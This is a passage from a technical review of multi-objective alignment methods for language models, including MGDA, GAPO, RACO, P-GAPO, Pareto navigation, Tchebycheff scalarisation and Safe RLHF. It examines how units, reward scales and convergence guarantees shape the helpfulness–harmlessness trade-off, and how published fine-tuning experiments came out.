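| Equally weighted sum | −0.60 | 2.56 | 0.16 |
| GAPO, gradients divided by length | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GAPO, gradients divided by squared length | −0.22 | 1.49 | 0.61 |

The weighted sum moves towards the second objective because every improvement in that loss now counts four times as much. This is equivalent to using weights of 0.2 and 0.8 in the original units.

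MGDA moves the other way. With small steps, it reduces both losses by equal amounts as long as both coefficients stay positive, which they do here. Since the second loss now uses a unit four times as fine, an equal reduction on paper is only a quarter as large in the original units. The difference between the first loss and the enlarged second loss therefore stays at its initial value of 2 − 8 = −6. On the segment where MGDA stops, this gives

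$$(x-1)^2 - 4(x+1)^2 = -6$$

and the solution between −1 and 1 is *x* ≈ 0.28. A developer who enlarged a safety loss to make it count for more would get what they wanted from a weighted sum and the opposite from MGDA.

If one objective is multiplied by 4, dividing each gradient by its length cancels that factor, so this version of GAPO ends at the same point as before. Dividing by the squared length overcorrects and moves the end point towards the enlarged objective.

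Rescaling the losses changes the multipliers, as in the first section's example, but the gradients can still cancel at the same points, so the same points are Pareto stationary. Pareto optimality doesn't change either, because multiplying a loss by a positive number never changes which of two models has the lower loss. All the end points in the table are Pareto optimal in both sets of units, so you can't tell from a proof of convergence that someone chose the wrong units.

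Spacing models evenly along the front has the same problem, because the length of a curve also depends on the units. The midpoint of the two-bowl front is at *x* = 0 in the original units but at about 0.35 after the change.

Some methods normalise the rewards instead. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes GDPO, which normalises the advantages for each reward separately before adding them. If this means dividing by the standard deviation, multiplying a reward by 4 has no effect. The unit for each reward is then the spread of its scores among the model's current answers. When those answers are almost equally harmless, a trivial difference in harmlessness can count as much as a large difference in helpfulness.

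### Why separate comparisons do not supply a common scale

Reward models learn from people's choices, but under the Bradley–Terry model those choices don't determine the rewards' zero point or relative scale.

Only differences between scores count, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, so the zero point is left open. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), it can differ from prompt to prompt. This doesn't affect training on a weighted sum, which only compares answers to the same prompt. But a rule such as "harmlessness of at least 5" has no fixed meaning without a fixed zero point.

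The scale is a more serious problem for weights. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one in which the noise in people's judgements follows a logistic distribution with scale *s*:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{s}\right)$$

The Bradley–Terry model sets *s* to 1. If annotators' judgements are noisier than that, the fitted rewards come out closer together. A one-point lead always means that annotators choose the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, so the unit of reward measures how reliably they notice a difference, not how much the difference matters.

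Suppose the first of two answers to a medical question is better organised but contains a subtle dosing error that could kill someone. If 95% of annotators judge it more helpful, it leads by 2.94 points on helpfulness. If only 60% judge it more harmful, the second answer leads by 0.41 points on harmlessness. With equal weights, the dangerous answer scores much higher overall. The safer answer scores higher only if the weight on harmlessness is above about 0.88.

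More annotators would make these percentages more precise, but wouldn't show how much helpfulness people would give up for a safer answer. People say which answer is more helpful in one dataset and which is more harmless in the other, but they never weigh the two against each other. Two groups who disagree completely about that trade-off could produce identical data.

The fitted scale may also depend on how the developers collected the comparisons. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when no Bradley–Terry reward matches people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on which responses they compared. Sampling those responses from a different model could therefore change the size of a point, even if the annotators and their opinions stayed the same.

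### Comparing both objectives at once

To find a common scale, people need to make judgements that involve both objectives. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such judgements can recover. An expert compares two sequences of actions and either prefers the first, prefers the second, calls them equally good, or calls them incomparable because each is better in a different way.

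The paper assumes that the expert has a separate utility for each objective. With two objectives, let δ<sub>1</sub> and δ<sub>2</sub> be the amounts by which the first sequence's utilities exceed the second's. Each label gets a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

| Label | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | (δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>)/2 |
| Second is better | −(δ<sub>1</sub> + δ<sub>2</sub>)/2 |
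| Equally good | a constant |
| Incomparable | γ\|δ<sub>1</sub> − δ<sub>2</sub>\|/√2 plus another constant |

The number γ describes how readily the expert responds to a conflict by calling the sequences incomparable.

Drago and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied comparisons, the labels determine the sum of the two utilities. They determine the difference only up to an unknown scale, and we can't tell from them which objective is which. The scale is unknown because γ and the difference appear only as a product. Suppose γ is 0.3 and the first sequence is better by 3 on one objective and worse by 1 on the other. The label probabilities are the same if γ is 0.6 and the first sequence is better by 2 on one objective and equal on the other, because in both cases the sum is 2 and the product of γ and the difference is 1.2. If the same change applies to every pair, no amount of data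 can show which description of the expert is correct.

This ambiguity changes the meaning of the weights. Suppose the learned difference between the two utilities is *c* times the true one. A weight *w* on the first learned utility then acts as a weight of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + c\left(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

on the true one, assuming the objectives have the right labels. If *c* is 0.5, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 act as 0.65 and 0.35. Even weights of 1 and 0 act only as 0.75 and 0.25, so the more one-sided trade-offs are out of reach. If *c* is 2, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 act as 1.1 and −0.1, and training rewards the model for doing worse on the second objective. Developers can keep *c* at or below 1 by fixing γ at a high enough value, but they need to know an upper limit for the expert's true γ.

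When *c* is below 1 and there are two objectives, any policy that maximises a weighted sum of the learned utilities is Pareto optimal for the true utilities. The policy can still balance the objectives differently than the developer requested, so here too Pareto optimality does not rule out a misunderstanding about the weights.

Equal weights are the exception, because they act as equal weights whatever *c* is. Here they also reproduce the expert's overall preference, which gives them a meaning they lack when people judge each objective separately. This depends on the paper's assumption that the expert's clear preferences follow the unweighted sum of the utilities, which builds the expert's exchange rate between objectives into the units. The proof also assumes that the utilities are linear in known features and that the expert uses "incomparable" to mean that the objectives conflict, not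 that the question is confusing.

With three objectives, infinitely many sets of utilities fit the same labels even if γ is known, and the guarantee for weighted sums is only approximate when the weights are far from equal. With more than three objectives, Drago and colleagues say their guarantees become vacuous.

Fitting the utilities brings back the problem of local optima. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, any model that treats large conflicts as incomparable has a loss that is non-convex in the utility differences for at least one label. A fit can therefore stop at a local optimum. Their error bound for such fits includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable pairs and does not shrink with more data. They give a procedure that finds the global optimum for two objectives, but finding an efficient one for three remains an open problem.

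## Guarantees for methods that aim at a stated trade-off

Even when a developer has settled the units of the objectives and knows which trade-off they want, the convergence bounds for MGDA do not include that preference. Other methods take a preference as an input, and some come with proofs. But a preference can appear in an algorithm, or even in a theorem, without determining where training ends.

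### RACO: a corrected step on the weighted loss

RACO begins with the gradient of the weighted loss, *g*<sub>0</sub> = *w*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub>. Following *g*<sub>0</sub> alone can make one objective worse, so RACO adds a correction, based on CAGrad, that helps the objective that improves least. A number *c* between 0 and 1 limits the correction to *c* times the length of *g*<sub>0</sub>. To find it, RACO chooses coefficients *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, non-negative and summing to one, that minimise

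$$G_p \cdot g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|, \qquad G_p = p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2$$

Chen and colleagues worried that these coefficients could favour an objective to which the user gave little weight. RACO therefore clips each coefficient to the user's weight, so that *p̃*<sub>i</sub> = min(*p*<sub>i</sub>, *w*<sub>i</sub>), and recomputes the average as *G̃*. The full update is

$$g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde G}{\|\tilde G\|}$$

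The table shows the effect on the earlier example, with gradients (2, 0) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for harmlessness.

| Weights | Update | Helpfulness rate | Harmlessness rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | no correction | 2.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | *c* = 0.4 | 2.0 | −0.4 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | *c* = 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | no correction | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | *c* = 0.8, not clipped | 0.70 | 0.70 |
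| 0.5, 0.5 | *c* = 0.8, clipped | 1.07 | 0.53 |

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, clipping makes no difference. The whole correction goes to harmlessness, and clipping its coefficient from 1 to 0.2 only shortens a vector that RACO then rescales to a fixed length. With equal weights, both coefficients are positive, and clipping moves the update back towards *g*<sub>0</sub>, which raises the average of the two rates from 0.70 to 0.80. This illustrates Theorem 3.2 of the paper, under which clipping never weakens the guaranteed decrease in the weighted loss when there are two objectives. The theorem compares RACO with the unclipped correction, not with plain gradient descent.

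Theorem 3.1 concerns the end point. If the losses are smooth and the step size η is small enough, any limit point of the run is stationary for the user's weighted loss 𝓛<sub>w</sub>, and therefore also Pareto stationary. After *T* steps, the smallest squared length that the gradient of 𝓛<sub>w</sub> has had so far is at most

$$\frac{2}{1-c^2}\cdot\frac{\mathcal{L}_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,T}$$

The user's weights are the multipliers at the limit point. In the two-bowl problem with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, RACO converges to (0.6, 0) from any starting point.

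However, plain gradient descent on the weighted loss converges to the same points. It is the case *c* = 0, where the bound is tightest. With *c* = 0.4, which Chen and colleagues used for several models, the bound is 1.2 times as large, and with *c* = 0.8 it is 2.8 times as large. The proof uses only the fact that a correction shorter than *g*<sub>0</sub> can't cancel it, so a correction in a random direction would satisfy the same theorem.

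The bound also gives little information about the starting model. When training starts at the reference model, every DPO loss equals log 2, or about 0.69, so 𝓛<sub>w</sub>(θ<sub>0</sub>) is the same for every starting model and every choice of weights.

Chen and colleagues report better trade-offs than training on the weighted loss gives, but the theorem cannot explain this improvement. One possible explanation is that a neural network's weighted loss is non-convex and can have many stationary points, and the correction may lead to a better one, although the proof gives no reason to expect this.

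Another is that training stops before it converges. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction starts reducing the harm to the second objective at the first step, and a short run could keep that benefit even if a long one would lose it. Sometimes the correction only slows training down. For a single pair of answers that two DPO objectives rank in opposite ways, the gradients are exactly opposed, and RACO's update is (1 − *c*)*g*<sub>0</sub>. With *c* = 0.4, the model moves towards the same end point at 60% of the speed, so after the same number of steps it is closer to the starting model.

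Generalisation could also matter, because the theorem concerns losses on a fixed set of preference pairs, while the experiments score new answers. Chen and colleagues state that they have no guarantee for generalisation or for training on small batches, which is how they ran RACO. With small batches, the correction depends on noisy gradients, so it may be wrong on average, as MGDA's vector can be.

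### P-GAPO: user weights on unit-length gradients

Li and colleagues extend GAPO to take a user's weights. Their variant, P-GAPO, divides each gradient by its length and adds the results:

$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\left(w_1\frac{g_1}{\|g_1\|} + w_2\frac{g_2}{\|g_2\|}\right)$$

They describe the resulting solutions as better aligned with the user's needs, but their Theorems 3.1 to 3.3 cover only MGDA and GAPO. With two objectives, a short calculation shows that the weights don't set the end point as a user would expect.

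At a Pareto stationary point where neither gradient is zero, the two gradients point in opposite directions. After normalisation they are *u* and −*u* for some vector *u* of length one, and the update is

$$\eta\,(w_1 - w_2)\,u$$

With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the step has length 0.6η, so training continues past the point. If the first objective has the larger weight, it always improves. When φ is the angle between the gradients, its rate is

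$$\|g_1\|\,(w_1 + w_2\cos\varphi) \ge (w_1 - w_2)\,\|g_1\|$$

This is positive until *g*<sub>1</sub> is zero. With exact gradients and small steps, P-GAPO therefore moves to an optimum of the favoured objective, or at least to a point where that objective's gradient is zero. This happens for any weight above one half, so the run can settle elsewhere only if the weights are equal, in which case P-GAPO is the same as GAPO with gradients divided by their lengths.

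In the two-bowl problem, P-GAPO in effect minimises a weighted sum of the distances to the two minima, whereas the ordinary weighted loss uses squared distances. Moving one unit along the segment between the minima shortens one distance by one unit and lengthens the other by the same amount, so moving toward the minimum with the larger weight always reduces P-GAPO's weighted sum. The table shows runs that start at (0, 0) with a step size of 0.01.

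| Weight on first objective | *x* after 50 steps | *x* after 100 steps | Steps to reach *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 5,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 500 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 167 |

A developer who stops every run after 100 steps gets an orderly set of trade-offs. Each is Pareto optimal, and they match the points where training on the weighted loss ends. But stopping after 50 steps gives a different set, and after 5,000 steps all three models are the same. The weights set how fast each model drifts, so its trade-off depends on when training stops. Tracing a front with P-GAPO in a fixed number of steps is therefore not evidence that the weights determine where training converges.

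The effect of a penalty for moving away from the reference model depends on where it is added. If each objective contains its own KL penalty, P-GAPO still drifts to the optimum of the favoured objective, but that optimum is now closer to the reference model. In the earlier drug-dose example, with three equally likely responses in the reference model and β = 0.1, P-GAPO reaches expected rewards of 0.998 for helpfulness and 0.001 for harmlessness whenever the weight on helpfulness is above one half. An ordinary weighted reward with a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness gives 0.53 and 0.44. Raising β to 1 brings P-GAPO's end point back to 0.64 and 0.31, but it is still the same for every weight above one half.

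If the developer instead adds the penalty's gradient after normalising the other gradients, the weights again have some effect on the trade-off. Suppose the penalty in the two-bowl problem is β/2 times the squared distance from (0, 0). The run then converges to *x* = (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>)/β, or to *x* = 1 if (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *w*<sub>2</sub>)/β is greater than 1. The trade-off therefore depends on the user's weights, β and the reference model.

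With three or more objectives, a run with unequal weights can settle between the optima instead of drifting to one of them. This can happen when no weight exceeds one half, because the weighted unit-length gradients can then cancel one another. If one weight exceeds one half, the other gradients combined can't cancel that objective's gradient.

### Pareto navigation and a convex counterexample

A user who can describe a preference as a function *F*, with lower values better, could ask for the Pareto optimal model with the lowest *F*. For instance, *F* could measure how far the losses are from a set of targets. Ye and Liu propose Pareto navigation gradient descent for this problem. At each step it takes the vector closest to the gradient of *F* among those that lower every loss fast enough:

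$$\min_v \tfrac12\|\nabla F - v\|^2 \quad\text{with } \nabla f_i \cdot v \ge \alpha\, g \text{ for every } i$$

The training step then subtracts η*v*. Here *g* is the squared length of the shortest average gradient, and α is a positive number the developer picks. When *g* falls below a small tolerance, the constraints no longer apply and the method follows the gradient of *F* alone. It therefore approaches the Pareto stationary points, steps away to reduce *F*, and comes back.

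Ye and Liu analyse the limit of very small steps. While *g* is above the tolerance, every loss falls at a rate of at least α*g*, so the run must come close to Pareto stationarity. Their Theorem 3 shows that if the method comes to rest outside the tolerance, and *F* and the losses are convex nearby, then no nearby point has a lower *F* and is at least as good on every loss.

Close to the front, this condition rules out almost nothing, so it does not guarantee the preferred trade-off. When the losses are strictly convex, no other point is at least as good on every loss as a Pareto optimal one. Every Pareto optimal point therefore meets the condition, whatever its value of *F*. Moving along the front always makes some loss worse, so the condition gives no basis for choosing one point on the front over another.

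Roy, So and Ma (2023), in *Optimization on Pareto sets*, give an example in which the method misses the preferred point. Its losses and preference function are

$$f_1 = \tfrac12(x+1)^2 + (x+1)y + y^2, \qquad f_2 = \tfrac12(x-1)^2 + (x-1)y + y^2$$

$$F = \tfrac12 x^2 + \tfrac12(y-1)^2$$

All three functions are strictly convex. As in the two-bowl problem, the Pareto optimal points form the segment from (−1, 0) to (1, 0). The best of them under *F* is (0, 0), where both losses are 0.5.

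A run that starts at (0, 0) leaves that point. Within the tolerance, the method follows *F* and moves the parameters straight up towards (0, 1). Outside the tolerance, it has to lower both losses, and the closest permitted vector lowers them at the same rate. Their difference, *f*<sub>1</sub> − *f*<sub>2</sub> = 2(*x* + *y*), stays constant, so the parameters move diagonally, down and to the right. Together, the upward and diagonal moves carry the run to the right along the edge of the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 for *g*, the run stops at about (0.79, 0.14).

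Shrinking the tolerance makes the outcome worse, because the stopping point approaches (1, 0), where the losses are 2 and 0 and *F* is 1, twice its value at the preferred point. In the limit, a user who asked for a balanced model gets the one that is best for the second objective alone. Only the constraint on *f*<sub>2</sub> binds at the stopping points, so they lie on a curve near the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Roy and colleagues place them on the line itself because they assume that both constraints bind, but the limit is the same.

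Other methods face the same difficulty. Roy and colleagues prove that no useful test for the preferred point can rely only on the gradients of *F* and the losses at a single point. Except in special cases, if every preferred point passes such a test, so does every Pareto stationary point. Whether *F* could be lower further along the front depends on the front's direction, which the gradients at that point don't determine.

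Their alternative, preference stationarity, uses second derivatives to find the direction. Let *x*\*(λ) be the point that minimises the weighted sum *f*<sub>λ</sub> = λ<sub>1</sub>*f*<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>m</sub>*f*<sub>m</sub>. When the losses are strongly convex, changing λ moves *x*\* along the front at the rate

$$\nabla x^*(\lambda) = -\big(\nabla^2 f_\lambda\big)^{-1}\,[\nabla f_1, \dots, \nabla f_m]$$

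A Pareto optimal point *x* is preference stationary if, for every set of multipliers λ that cancels the gradients there, no change to other multipliers λ′ lowers *F* to first order:

$$\nabla F(x)^\top\, \nabla x^*(\lambda)\,(\lambda' - \lambda) \ge 0$$

In the example, the formula gives a horizontal direction along the front. The gradient of *F* at (0, 0) is vertical, so (0, 0) passes. At (1, 0), increasing the multiplier on *f*<sub>1</sub> moves the point left and lowers *F*, so (1, 0) fails.

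Roy and colleagues also give an algorithm that alternates between adjusting the multipliers and training on the weighted sum they define. It reaches an approximately preference stationary point, with error ε, in a number of rounds at most proportional to 1/ε². This guarantee covers the user's preference as well as the objectives, but it is local, since *F* can have several local minima along the front. It also requires strongly convex losses with smooth second derivatives, and a language model's losses are not convex in its parameters. For a model with four billion parameters, the matrix of second derivatives has about 1.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries, so a practical version of the algorithm would have to approximate it.

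### Ratios of losses and Tchebycheff scalarisation

Some users may find it easier to state a relation between the final losses than a function of them. Given positive numbers *r*<sub>1</sub>, …, *r*<sub>m</sub>, ratio methods look for a Pareto optimal point with

$$r_1 f_1(\theta) = r_2 f_2(\theta) = \dots = r_m f_m(\theta)$$

A larger number means that the loss should be lower. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* has a looser version of this aim and confines each model to a range of trade-offs. Exact Pareto optimal search, which Mahapatra and Rajan published in 2020, aims for the exact ratio. According to Ye and Liu, it relies on a special property of ratio problems: some direction always improves every loss, brings the ratio closer to the target, or does both. General preference functions lack this property. In a small test with ten parameters and two losses, both this method and Pareto navigation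 reached the requested ratios, so the counterexample doesn't mean that navigation always fails.

The front may contain no point with the requested ratio. The point that a ratio selects also depends on where each loss has its zero. In the two-bowl problem, ratio numbers of 0.8 and 0.2 lead to *x* = 0.33. Adding 1 to the second loss changes no comparison between models, but the same ratio numbers then lead to *x* = 0.21.

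Tchebycheff scalarisation measures each objective from its own best attainable value instead. In the form that *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* uses for expected rewards, training minimises the largest weighted shortfall:

$$\max_i\; w_i\,\big(J_i^* + \iota - J_i(\theta)\big)$$

Here *J*<sub>i</sub>\* is the highest attainable value of objective *i*, and ι is a small positive constant. Only the largest weighted shortfall counts, so a large gain on one objective cannot make up for a large shortfall on another, as it could in a weighted sum.

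In the first section's table, the best attainable score is 9 on each objective, so the shortfalls are 0 and 7 for model A, 3 and 4 for model B, which scores (6, 5), and 6 and 0 for model C. With equal weights, the method selects B, which no weighted sum would select. The weights also control the trade-off when the front is straight. For the drug question without a KL penalty, a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness leads to expected rewards of 0.7 and 0.3, whereas a weighted sum would always choose the full answer.

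*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* proves that a policy is weakly Pareto optimal exactly when it minimises the worst weighted shortfall for some set of positive weights. If the minimiser for a given set of weights is unique, it is Pareto optimal. There can be more than one minimiser. For example, when the weight on helpfulness is tiny, harmlessness determines the worst shortfall for both C and the refusing model E, so they tie. These results concern the global minimum. The paper's algorithm approaches that minimum when there are finitely many states and actions, and the number of samples it needs to come within ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε².

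With the same two numbers, 0.8 and 0.2, the methods reach different points in the two-bowl problem.

| Method | End point *x* | First loss | Second loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum or RACO | 0.60 | 0.16 | 2.56 |
| P-GAPO, after a long run | 1.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
| Ratio of losses or Tchebycheff | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

The ratio and Tchebycheff methods both make the second loss four times the first. They agree here because the lowest attainable loss is zero for both objectives. The weighted sum makes the second loss sixteen times the first, because its weights set the ratio of the gradients and each loss grows with the square of the distance.

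The maximum in the Tchebycheff formula has a kink wherever two shortfalls are equal, which is often where the solution lies. Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation*, use a smooth version for losses:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\log\sum_i \exp\big(\tau\, w_i\,|f_i(\theta) - f_i^*|\big)$$

where *f*<sub>i</sub>\* is the lowest value that objective *i* can reach by itself. The larger the number τ, the closer this comes to the maximum. Their method, MOSEL, trains a single network that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change the trade-off after training.

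The weights appear throughout MOSEL's training problem, but its Theorem 1 guarantees only that a solution is Pareto stationary. At such a point the multipliers are proportional to

$$w_i \exp\big(\tau\, w_i\,|f_i - f_i^*|\big)$$

so they depend on the losses the network has reached as well as on the request. A network stuck at a poor stationary point can meet this condition while being far from the Tchebycheff solution for those weights. The theorem also assumes that one set of shared parameters is optimal for every choice of weights at once. During training, MOSEL draws one set of weights at random for each batch. Gradients that cancel on average over these draws may not cancel for any particular user.

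### Thresholds on some objectives

A developer may have a minimum standard for one objective and want as much as possible of the other. Safe RLHF, a method that Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats harmlessness this way. As Li and colleagues write it, the problem is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{with } c(x,y) \le 0$$

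where *r* is the helpfulness reward and *c* is now a learned cost that measures harm. Training subtracts μ times the cost from the reward. It raises μ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it towards zero while the cost is below.

If the model and μ both settle at a point that meets the limit, the gradients of the penalised reward and the cost cancel there, with μ setting their relative weight. The point is therefore Pareto stationary. The developer chooses the level and training finds the weight, which is the reverse of how a weighted sum works. The developer doesn't need to know the shape of the front in advance. For the drug question with β = 0.1, requiring an expected harmlessness of at least 0.3 gives an expected helpfulness of about 0.69 and a μ of about 0.91.

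If the model can set the probability of each answer freely, this problem is convex, and its solution is the best policy that meets the threshold on average. For a neural network, when training converges, we know only that small changes to the network can't improve the result. If no attainable model meets the threshold, the problem has no solution and μ keeps rising.

A single μ also controls only the average cost, even though the formula above applies the limit to every answer. A model could therefore meet the limit on average by being very safe on most prompts and dangerous on a few. Comparisons between answers don't determine the zero point of a reward, so developers need other data, such as labels for whether an answer is acceptable, to give the limit a meaning.

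Training may not settle. In the first section's table, B is the most helpful model with a harmlessness of at least 5. But for any fixed μ, A or C scores higher than B on the reward minus μ times the harm, because B lies in a dent. Training can therefore switch between A, which breaks the limit, and C, which more than meets it. If it spends 3/7 of its time at C, average harmlessness is exactly 5 and average helpfulness is about 6.4, slightly above B's 6. However, a developer who keeps only the final model gets either A or C.

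Switching of this kind can also occur on smooth problems when training alternates between updating the model and updating μ, with each update based on the other's latest value. In that case, a proof about the average over a run doesn't guarantee anything about the model that the developer deploys. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* seeks a guarantee for the last model in the run instead.

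## What fine-tuning experiments on language models found

The papers on GAPO, PAMA, MGDA-Decoupled and RACO also report fine-tuning experiments on language models. All four score the results with formulas or other models.

| Method | Models | Objectives | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAPO | Mistral-7B | helpfulness, harmlessness | the reward models from training; GPT-4o |
| PAMA | GPT-2, GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2 7B | response length plus sentiment, humour or harmlessness | the reward functions from training |
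| MGDA-Decoupled | Gemma 2 (2.6 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | instruction following, honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness | GPT-4o |
| RACO | Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B | summary quality with conciseness or faithfulness; helpfulness with harmlessness | held-out preference pairs; judge models; GPT-5.1 |

### GAPO and MGDA from the same starting model

Li and colleagues started every run from the same fine-tuned Mistral-7B and trained it on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the trained models on about 8,200 other prompts from that dataset and on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which they had not used for training. On HH-RLHF, they scored helpfulness on 6,240 prompts and harmlessness on 2,312 different ones.

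| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless | HH-RLHF: helpful | HH-RLHF: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.33 | 1.78 | 5.75 | 5.25 |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 9.44 | −5.02 |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | −2.53 | 13.07 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 7.62 | 5.70 |
| Fast RL | 6.93 | 6.08 | 12.37 | 8.54 |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 10.90 | 8.22 |
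| GAPO, gradients divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 12.56 | 9.82 |
| GAPO, gradients divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 | 12.87 | 9.58 |

Both versions of GAPO scored higher than MGDA on both objectives and both datasets, but neither version dominates the other. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the version that divides by length scored 1.11 points higher on harmlessness and 0.19 points lower on helpfulness than the version that divides by squared length. A developer using a weighted sum of these scores would prefer the squared version only if the weight on helpfulness were above about 0.85. On HH-RLHF the threshold is about 0.44, so with equal weights the preferred version depends on which dataset supplies the test prompts.

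MGDA and both versions of GAPO are designed to find Pareto stationary points, but they produced three different trade-offs. Two attainable models beat MGDA's on both scores, but MGDA's model might not be dominated on the objectives that the theorems concern, because those include a KL penalty that the scores leave out. With the paper's β of 0.05, the first GAPO model's lead of 0.14 in helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF would disappear if its KL divergence from the reference model were 2.8 larger than MGDA's. That is a small difference for answers of up to 512 tokens, and the paper doesn't report the divergences.

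On PKU-SafeRLHF, each single-objective run scored highest on its own objective. On HH-RLHF, the model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44 for helpfulness, lower than MGDA, Fast RL and both versions of GAPO, which were all also trained for harmlessness. The helpfulness-only run therefore doesn't mark the helpful end of the front on those prompts. It may have scored lower because it learned behavior that scores well only on prompts like those in its training data.

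The reward models that produced these scores had also guided the training, so a high score could partly reflect their errors. As a check, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each model with the starting model. It judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. GPT-4o rated the version of GAPO that divides by length well above the one that divides by squared length, although their reward-model scores were close. The criteria for harmlessness also included following the user's instructions and, once an answer was safe, adding helpful information, so a model could raise its harmlessness score by being more helpful.

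The scores are easier to interpret with an example from the paper, in which the user asks for a subtle joke that mocks someone's appearance.

- The model trained for helpfulness alone wrote an insult, and the one trained for harmlessness alone refused.
- MGDA's model wrote a backhanded compliment about a "particular sense of style".
- GAPO with gradients divided by length declined and suggested kinder things to say.
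- The answer printed for the other version of GAPO is the starting model's refusal, word for word.

One prompt can't show how often each model behaves this way. But a person could reasonably prefer MGDA's answer to GAPO's here, even though MGDA's average scores are lower.

### Safe RLHF and its threshold

Safe RLHF is the only method in this comparison for which the developers set a target for the final scores before training. It trains the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a limit, which Li and colleagues set at a harmlessness score of 0.

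On PKU-SafeRLHF, the Safe RLHF model met the limit on average, with a harmlessness score of 1.83. But Fast RL, MGDA and both versions of GAPO also met it, with helpfulness scores 1.9 to 2.7 points higher. Unless those models moved much further from the reference model, Safe RLHF fell far short of its own target.

Li and colleagues suspect the starting model was the cause. It already nearly met the safety requirement, so the weight on harmlessness fell quickly. This could explain why harmlessness hardly changed, but not why helpfulness stayed so low. With little weight on harmlessness, training should have resembled the helpfulness-only run, which reached 9.52, at least until the safety requirement began to matter. The run may have ended too early, or the weight on harmlessness may have stayed high enough to hold helpfulness back.

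### PAMA and response length

He and Maghsudi used response length as one of the two objectives in all three of their main experiments. They trained GPT-2 (125 million parameters) to write long, positive film reviews, GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion) to give long, funny answers, and LLaMA-2 7B to give long, harmless ones. They compared PAMA with a fixed weighted sum, whose weights they don't state, and with a method they call MGDA-UB. The table shows mean rewards on test prompts for the smallest and largest models.

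| Model | Reward | MGDA-UB | Weighted sum | PAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sentiment | 1.47 | 1.62 | 2.32 |
| GPT-2 | length | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | harmlessness | −0.28 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | length | 9.08 | 5.35 | 3.14 |

On GPT-2, PAMA did better on both objectives, with training curves averaged over eight random seeds. The larger models had one seed each. On GPT-2 XL, PAMA improved both humour and length, the weighted sum improved mainly length, and MGDA-UB got worse on both.

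The paper's LLaMA-2 figures show a trade-off between harmlessness and length, although the paper describes the result as another success on both objectives. PAMA's model was the most harmless but wrote the shortest answers. The length reward is the number of characters divided by 140, so the average answers were about 440 characters long for PAMA, 750 for the weighted sum and 1,270 for MGDA-UB. None of the three models dominates another. With equal weights on the two rewards, MGDA-UB scores highest and PAMA lowest. PAMA scores highest only if harmlessness has a weight above about 0.89, and this threshold would change if the length reward used a different divisor.

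The comparison also says little about MGDA itself. The original MGDA-UB, which Sener and Koltun published in 2018, works with gradients at a network's shared hidden layer. The version in these experiments instead finds its coefficients from the advantages, as PAMA does. If both methods do this separately for each token, they treat most tokens in the same way:

| Advantages of a token | MGDA-UB as implemented here | PAMA |
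|---|---|---|
| both positive | uses the smaller one | uses the smaller one |
| one positive, one negative | no update | no update |
| both negative | makes the token less likely | no update |

In that case, the methods differ only on tokens that are worse than expected for both objectives. The large gaps between them would come from PAMA ignoring negative advantages, not from a better way of balancing objectives. A weighted sum that also ignored negative advantages would have been a useful control, but the experiments don't include one.

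### MGDA-Decoupled and four related objectives

Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers per prompt, each rated from 1 to 5 on every objective. For each objective, they made preference pairs from answers whose ratings differed. They trained for one epoch on 49,000 prompts and kept 15,000 for testing.

On each test prompt, GPT-4o compared the trained model's answer with the dataset's "golden" answer, the one with the highest total rating. The table gives net win rates (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses) for Gemma.

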